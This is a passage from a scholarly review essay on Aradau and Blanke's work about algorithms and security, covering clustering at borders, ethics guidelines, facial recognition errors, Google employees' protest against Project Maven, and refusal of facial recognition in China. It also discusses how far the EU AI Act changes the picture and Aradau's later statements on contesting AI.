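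Even so, the sentence identifies a problem for Amoore. If an analyst at an intelligence agency accepts her argument and admits that every identification of a suspect is doubtful, this helps the suspect only if they, or someone acting for them, have somewhere to use that doubt. Amoore locates politics largely inside the algorithm, in the alternatives that its single output conceals, while Aradau and Blanke locate it among the people who gather around the algorithm and fight over it. Her approach lets a reader find something to contest in a system that has caused no public controversy, which is harder with theirs, but it explains less about who will contest it.

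Thornton raises a similar doubt on economic grounds. Amoore wants people to find ways of being together that "resist the algorithmic forces of attribution", meaning the assembly of data into attributes that then define a person. Thornton is not sure this will ever be possible while whole industries make money by combining data points to identify and target people, and she cites the troubles of Google's AI ethics team as a warning.

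Aradau and Blanke give more attention to companies and workers, but the doubt applies to them as well. By their own account, Google went on working with the Defense Department on other AI projects, and Project Maven relied on low-skilled workers to label images, in an industry that pays some people as little as a dollar an hour. Aradau and Blanke reply that the letter did not simply fail, because a scene "does not succeed or fail" but continues to unfold. This reply is too easy, because the employees wanted Google out of the business of war, and by that measure they succeeded on one contract. If no outcome could count as failure, the claim that politics survives becomes true by definition, and Rouvroy has nothing to answer.

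Another contributor to the forum, Till Straube of Goethe University Frankfurt, admires Amoore's book but finds its idea of algorithmic embodiment vague. Amoore writes that an algorithm's doubt is "felt, lived, and sensed" as it learns, and Straube asks what body she has in mind. The question matters because her ethics depends on a likeness between human and algorithmic accounts. A person who gives a poor account of an action can feel shame, or be asked again and answer differently, but it is not obvious what corresponds to this in a set of adjusted weights. Aradau and Blanke avoid the difficulty by describing algorithms as chains of human and mechanical work that include the people who choose the data and set the thresholds.

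Straube also notes that Amoore approaches engineers as an outsider and tends to describe technical workings through quotation. He considers this productive because she deliberately uses the double meanings of words such as "bias" and "attribution". Her approach means that her book and Aradau and Blanke's provide different kinds of evidence even where they share a case, as with SKYNET. Amoore interprets what technical people say and write about their systems, while Aradau and Blanke also train models and compare the results.

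### Clusters and illegibility

In *On Phantom Publics, Clusters, and Collectives*, Marie Petersmann and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche (2024) apply Aradau and Blanke's work on the algorithmic subject to borders. They describe border algorithms as sorting people into shifting "clusters". In machine learning, a cluster is a group of cases that lie close together in the data. It need not match any nationality or class, its members may not know they belong to it, and it can change when the data change.

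The concept describes SKYNET better than "anomaly" does, because SKYNET searched for people who resembled earlier targets. It also makes Aradau and Blanke's worry about collective action more concrete. Unlike workers in one factory, who can meet and organise, travellers whom a program has grouped by their routes and payment methods have no reason to know about one another.

Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche oppose calls to restore the liberal subject. This objection does not apply to Rouvroy, Amoore, or Aradau and Blanke, none of whom wants to restore it. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche also defend illegibility, or remaining unreadable to the system, as a form of resistance. This is close to Amoore's hope of escaping attribution, but it fits poorly with Rouvroy's view that people become subjects by appearing before one another and speaking.

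Aradau and Blanke fall somewhere between these positions. They take from Rancière the idea that excluded people become political by making themselves visible, which a person in hiding cannot do. Yet they count encryption and shared or anonymous identities among the ways people make claims, and they list encryption and hacking beside letters and petitions as tools of friction. People can combine hiding and visibility by hiding from the database while speaking in public, as the Google employees did when they signed their letter without releasing their names.

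Illegibility is also risky on Aradau and Blanke's own account of anomaly detection, because a traveller might look suspicious for having hardly any digital record. If thousands of people dropped out of the data, a thin record would be ordinary and would not single anyone out. This form of resistance therefore depends on the kind of collective action that clusters make hard to organise.

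## The dispute over ethics guidelines, law and refusal

By 2021 Google, the engineers' association IEEE and an expert group of the European Commission had published ethical principles for artificial intelligence. Critics mostly complained that the principles were too weak. The AI Now Institute in New York saw little oversight behind them, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt noted that ethics lacks the force of law. Aradau and Blanke report these complaints in chapter 6 of their book, then ask what ethics guidelines achieve even when nobody enforces them.

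They answer that ethics guidelines determine who takes part in the argument. The guidelines address engineers and companies as the people who will make ethical choices, and everyone else as users whose concerns the engineers should build into the design. Migrants whose fingerprints the border police collect, for example, have no say in what an ethical fingerprint database would be. Guidelines are a technique of government in Foucault's sense because they shape how engineers behave. They also pre-empt open conflict, or dissensus.

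Vague wording makes this easier. "Do no harm" could guide a drone pilot, a credit-scoring company or a border guard, as long as nobody specifies whose harm counts. Aradau and Blanke draw a parallel with Maja Zehfuss's argument that ethical justifications have made wars look legitimate without making them less violent. The parallel suits the published principles, which make up most of the chapter's evidence. To establish how far the principles change what engineers build, researchers would have to study engineers at work.

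### Errors and explanations

Chapter 7 extends the argument to accountability, with facial recognition as the main case. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with arrest photographs, and those members were disproportionately people of colour. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, whose system was among those tested, later said it had cut its error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times.

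Aradau and Blanke object that this kind of accountability treats discrimination as a fault that the next version will repair, so the system stays desirable whatever an audit finds. Aradau and Bunz (2022), in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, describe a dilemma for critics on the left: software that recognises people of colour more accurately also makes them easier to watch and police. (Mercedes Bunz studies digital culture at King's College London.)

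There is also no neutral measure of error. The networking site LinkedIn prefers to miss some fake accounts, because a real user blocked by mistake may never return. Police searching a crowd accept many false alarms to avoid missing a suspect. In an example from the book, a crowd of 10,000 people contains ten known thieves. A program that flags nobody would be 99.9 per cent accurate but useless. A program that flags all ten thieves and 90 innocent people would be only 99.1 per cent accurate, and nine in ten of the people it flags would be innocent. An auditor can count these mistakes, but someone else has to decide whether catching ten thieves justifies stopping 90 innocent people.

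Engineers also offer "explainable AI", which often means running a second program to explain the first one's output. With facial recognition, the second program may highlight the parts of a face that produced a match. This shows where the system found a resemblance, but not whether the two photographs show the same person. Research found that such visual explanations led even designers to trust the systems too much. Aradau and Blanke conclude that explainable AI serves mainly to win trust, which lets companies keep selling models that nobody can understand.

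That conclusion is convincing for explanations added afterwards, but less so for the alternative they report from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants engineers to build models that people can interpret from the start. A rejected loan applicant could use such a model to find out why and dispute the decision. Error counts can also help people who want to stop a technology altogether. Campaigners for a ban on facial recognition cite its failures, and Aradau and Blanke themselves say that refusals can build on errors.

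### Friction at Google

Aradau and Blanke call their first alternative to ethics guidelines friction, meaning action that slows a technology down or pushes it in another direction. Their main example is the Google employees' letter against Project Maven. The letter also used moral language, but neither the company nor international law had adopted its position that Google "should not be in the business of war". The employees took this position together in a workplace, where staff rarely get a vote. Aradau and Blanke say such action can turn an algorithm into what the political theorist Bonnie Honig calls a "public thing", an object around which people gather and act.

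Much of what followed looked like the ethics they criticise. Google wrote its AI principles after the controversy. A Pentagon advisory board under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, drew up ethical principles for military AI. Google appointed an outside ethics board and dissolved it a week later, after public criticism of its members. It then forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, who had co-written a paper criticising very large language models. Her successor spoke of "responsible AI" and promised to overcome polarising conflict in the company.

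Aradau and Blanke treat these events as further frictions, but they could equally be signs that Google had learned to absorb protest. The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from the workers. When employees of Google's parent company Alphabet formed a union, a statement about it said that earlier organising had forced executives to drop Maven and a censored search engine for China. Aradau and Blanke concede that the letter challenged only military AI, not the company's ordinary products.

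Their other example of friction is a series of workshops with twenty teenagers. Each received a smartphone with an app, developed at Aradau's university, that recorded which phone masts and internet addresses the other apps contacted. The group could tell from the mast data that one participant had been in three British cities on two days. All three had major universities, and the participant had gone to open days there. The exercise showed what a marketer could infer from a phone, but gave the teenagers no way to prevent it. Aradau and Blanke acknowledge that neither the letter nor the workshops stopped companies from building military AI or extracting data.

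### Refusal in China

Refusal goes further than friction, since people who refuse want a technology undone or kept out. Aradau and Blanke look for refusal in China partly to challenge an American picture of the country as a place of total surveillance where nobody objects.

Guo Bing, a law professor, held an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park. He sued when the park switched from checking visitors' fingerprints to scanning their faces. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and refund his fee, but he kept appealing because he wanted a ruling on whether a zoo may collect facial data at all. Another law professor, Lao Dongyan, opposed facial recognition at the entrance to her housing block. Schoolchildren in Jiaxing found they could open a company's parcel lockers by holding up a printed photograph of the parcel's owner.

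These cases refute the idea that Chinese citizens simply accept facial recognition, but they are weaker evidence of resistance to the state. Guo sued a zoo, and the Economist Intelligence Unit reported that he was happy for the government to scan faces in the public interest. Aradau and Blanke consider such reports too dismissive of his case. They also mention the surveillance of the Uyghur minority, but none of their examples of refusal comes from Uyghurs, for whom refusing would be far more dangerous.

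The same chapter describes a Russian case that is closer to a direct challenge. Alyona Popova sued over Moscow's use of facial recognition against protesters, and a district court rejected her claim after the city argued that she could not prove the system had identified her. The journalist Ahmad Zaidan had a similar difficulty with SKYNET, because people under secret surveillance rarely have the evidence a court requires.

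### Are guidelines already law?

Mignot-Mahdavi agrees with Aradau and Blanke that ethics guidelines do little to curb oppression, but gives a different reason. She attributes to them the view that ethics fails because it lacks legal force. In their book, they summarise this as the view of other critics before making their own argument. Her correction therefore departs less from the book than it appears to, and she says that it suits their intuitions better.

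Her position is anti-formalist: she identifies law by its effects, not by its formal source or binding status. If people adopt a document to regulate a practice, and it actually shapes or stabilises that practice, she is willing to call it law. In her view, a manual or toolkit can therefore entrench discrimination even if no parliament passed it. She argues that lawyers who call such a document "soft" or "quasi-law" make its power harder to see, and that calling it law would let people contest it fully.

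The book's chapter on Facebook supports her better than its chapter on ethics does, because it shows the company applying its own rules before German law and more widely. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large platforms to remove unlawful posts or face fines of up to €50 million. When a user complained, Facebook's moderators first checked the post against the company's community standards, and considered German law only if the post passed. On Instagram, which Facebook owns, posts that broke the company's guidelines were removed worldwide, while those that broke only German law were hidden just from users in Germany.

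But the same case raises a doubt about her remedy, because legal status did not give users a better chance to object. Users could appeal against a removal under the platforms' own guidelines, but the German act gave them no appeal against the platforms' decisions. People whose posts are removed gain little from a scholar calling the guidelines law unless a court or some other body will hear their complaints. Her test also requires evidence of effects, so a guideline that engineers ignore would not count as law.

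Part of Aradau and Blanke's book is now out of date. When they wrote it, the European Commission had only proposed an AI law. They reported that the proposal was vague about which systems were high-risk, concentrated on the companies providing them, and drew criticism for largely ignoring the people affected. The proposal has since become the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, so it is no longer accurate to describe the government of AI in the European Union as mainly a matter of voluntary ethics.

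Many of the Act's obligations have not yet taken effect, however. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a law firm's notice that Colorado had also reopened its AI statute, repealing and replacing it. Until such duties apply, company policies and voluntary codes have more room to set the rules followed in practice, which lends some support to Mignot-Mahdavi's argument.

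Legally binding rules also don't resolve the book's main complaint, because a legislature can impose strict duties on companies without giving migrants or suspects any say in them. Even legal rights may not protect the people in the book's security cases. Aradau and Blanke point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows restrictions on people's data rights for reasons of national security, defence and public security.

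### Doubts about privacy law

Aradau and Blanke doubt that the individual rights granted by data protection law are enough. They cite the research group AlgorithmWatch, which argued that algorithmic discrimination may become visible only when groups are compared. For example, a bank that lawfully processes accurate data on every applicant could still reject people from one district twice as often as their neighbours, and no applicant could discover this from their own file.

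Mignot-Mahdavi goes further and suggests that privacy law contributes to the problem. Privacy lawyers want to protect the data that systems can capture, while security agencies and advertisers want to use them, but both sides assume that these data hold the most valuable knowledge about a person. She draws on Rouvroy's criticism of the "fetishism" of personal data and asks whether protecting people might require seeing them as unreadable.

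She identifies a real assumption in the law, but she gives no case in which a privacy right made surveillance worse. Guo's case counts against her, since the order to delete his facial data rested on the idea that a face is data worth protecting. A warning in the book from the digital anthropologist Payal Arora also applies to her proposal. Arora objects to treating privacy as the same need everywhere, because activists in the Global South may need to be visible to speak out against oppression.

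### The charge of solutionism

Solutionism is the belief that experts can fix the problems technology raises by applying the right legal or technical tool. Mignot-Mahdavi thinks most international lawyers who write about technology share this belief, and she praises Aradau and Blanke for avoiding it in the first two parts of their book. But she finds it in the third part, where they hope that scenes of conflict over algorithms can become democratic. She takes this as a sign of how hard it is even for self-critical scholars to give up the wish to "elucidate, diagnose and solve".

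Aradau and Blanke make the case for this hope in their conclusion. They accept that algorithms limit the conditions for political action, but argue that friction, refusal and resistance let people confront those who govern with algorithms. A controversy can then become a "worksite of democracy". The philosopher Étienne Balibar uses the phrase "democratization of democracy" to mean that people revive older, more radical forms of participation or invent new ones. Blanke repeats this argument in a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, where he asks how algorithmic reason can be politicised.

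This answers the charge, strictly read. The people who act in their examples are mostly employees, customers and teenagers rather than experts with a remedy, and their claim is only that a scene "can" become democratic. Mignot-Mahdavi shares some of the hope, since she wants guidelines recognised as law so that people can contest them.

Aradau and Blanke do not explain why conflict should make anything more democratic. Google's staff could have petitioned for more Pentagon contracts, and that too would have been an open dispute. Aradau and Blanke could use as a test Rancière's idea that politics begins when people who count for nothing make themselves visible. But the letter's signatories worked for one of the world's most powerful companies. The low-paid workers who labelled the drone footage were the people who counted for nothing, and the letter did not make them visible. Aradau and Bunz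 come close to this criticism when they observe that protests by technology workers have left such "microworkers" out of sight.

### Aradau's later statements

Aradau and Bunz also describe VFRAME, a project that builds AI for different ends. This small group, founded by the artist Adam Harvey, trains software to find cluster munitions in videos from the war in Syria. Human rights researchers have thousands of hours of footage, which is too much to watch and traumatic to see. Because images of the munitions are rare, the group makes 3D models of them, places the models in simulated war zones and trains the software on the resulting pictures. Volunteers draw boxes around the munitions in real footage, and the software improves with each round of labelling.

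VFRAME works much as Project Maven did, and even depends on the steady reduction of error that Aradau and Blanke distrust in chapter 7. Together, the two works suggest that Aradau is concerned with who does the work, who controls it and whom it serves, and does not object to accuracy itself.

The same article contains Aradau's most direct comment on warnings about AI catastrophe. She and Bunz cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of writing that presents AI as a disaster to come. They grant that such books encourage a needed distrust, but argue that the books also play down human agency and deter people from engaging with AI now, while companies keep developing ordinary systems undisturbed. They offer little evidence for these political effects. Their article opens with a counterexample, a 2021 letter in which over 140 AI researchers, alarmed by autonomous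 weapons, asked the German government to act. They do not assess how likely a catastrophe is or discuss technical research on preventing one, so the article provides no basis for attributing to Aradau a position on AI safety as a field.

In 2025 Aradau was still placing her hopes in workers and campaigners. At an event reported in King's College London's *War over AI, not with AI* (2025), she argued that all data are potentially security data, which makes any private company that works with data a security company. She counted strikes, whistleblowing and civil society campaigns as forms of democratic contestation, and noted that they are slow, whereas people promote AI for its speed. Another speaker, Tony Reeves of the consultancy Deloitte, thought government regulation was too slow, because the technology has moved on by the time officials agree on a rule. Contestation has the same weakness.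 The Google letter came early enough to affect a contract, but a campaign that takes years does little to help someone a system has already flagged.
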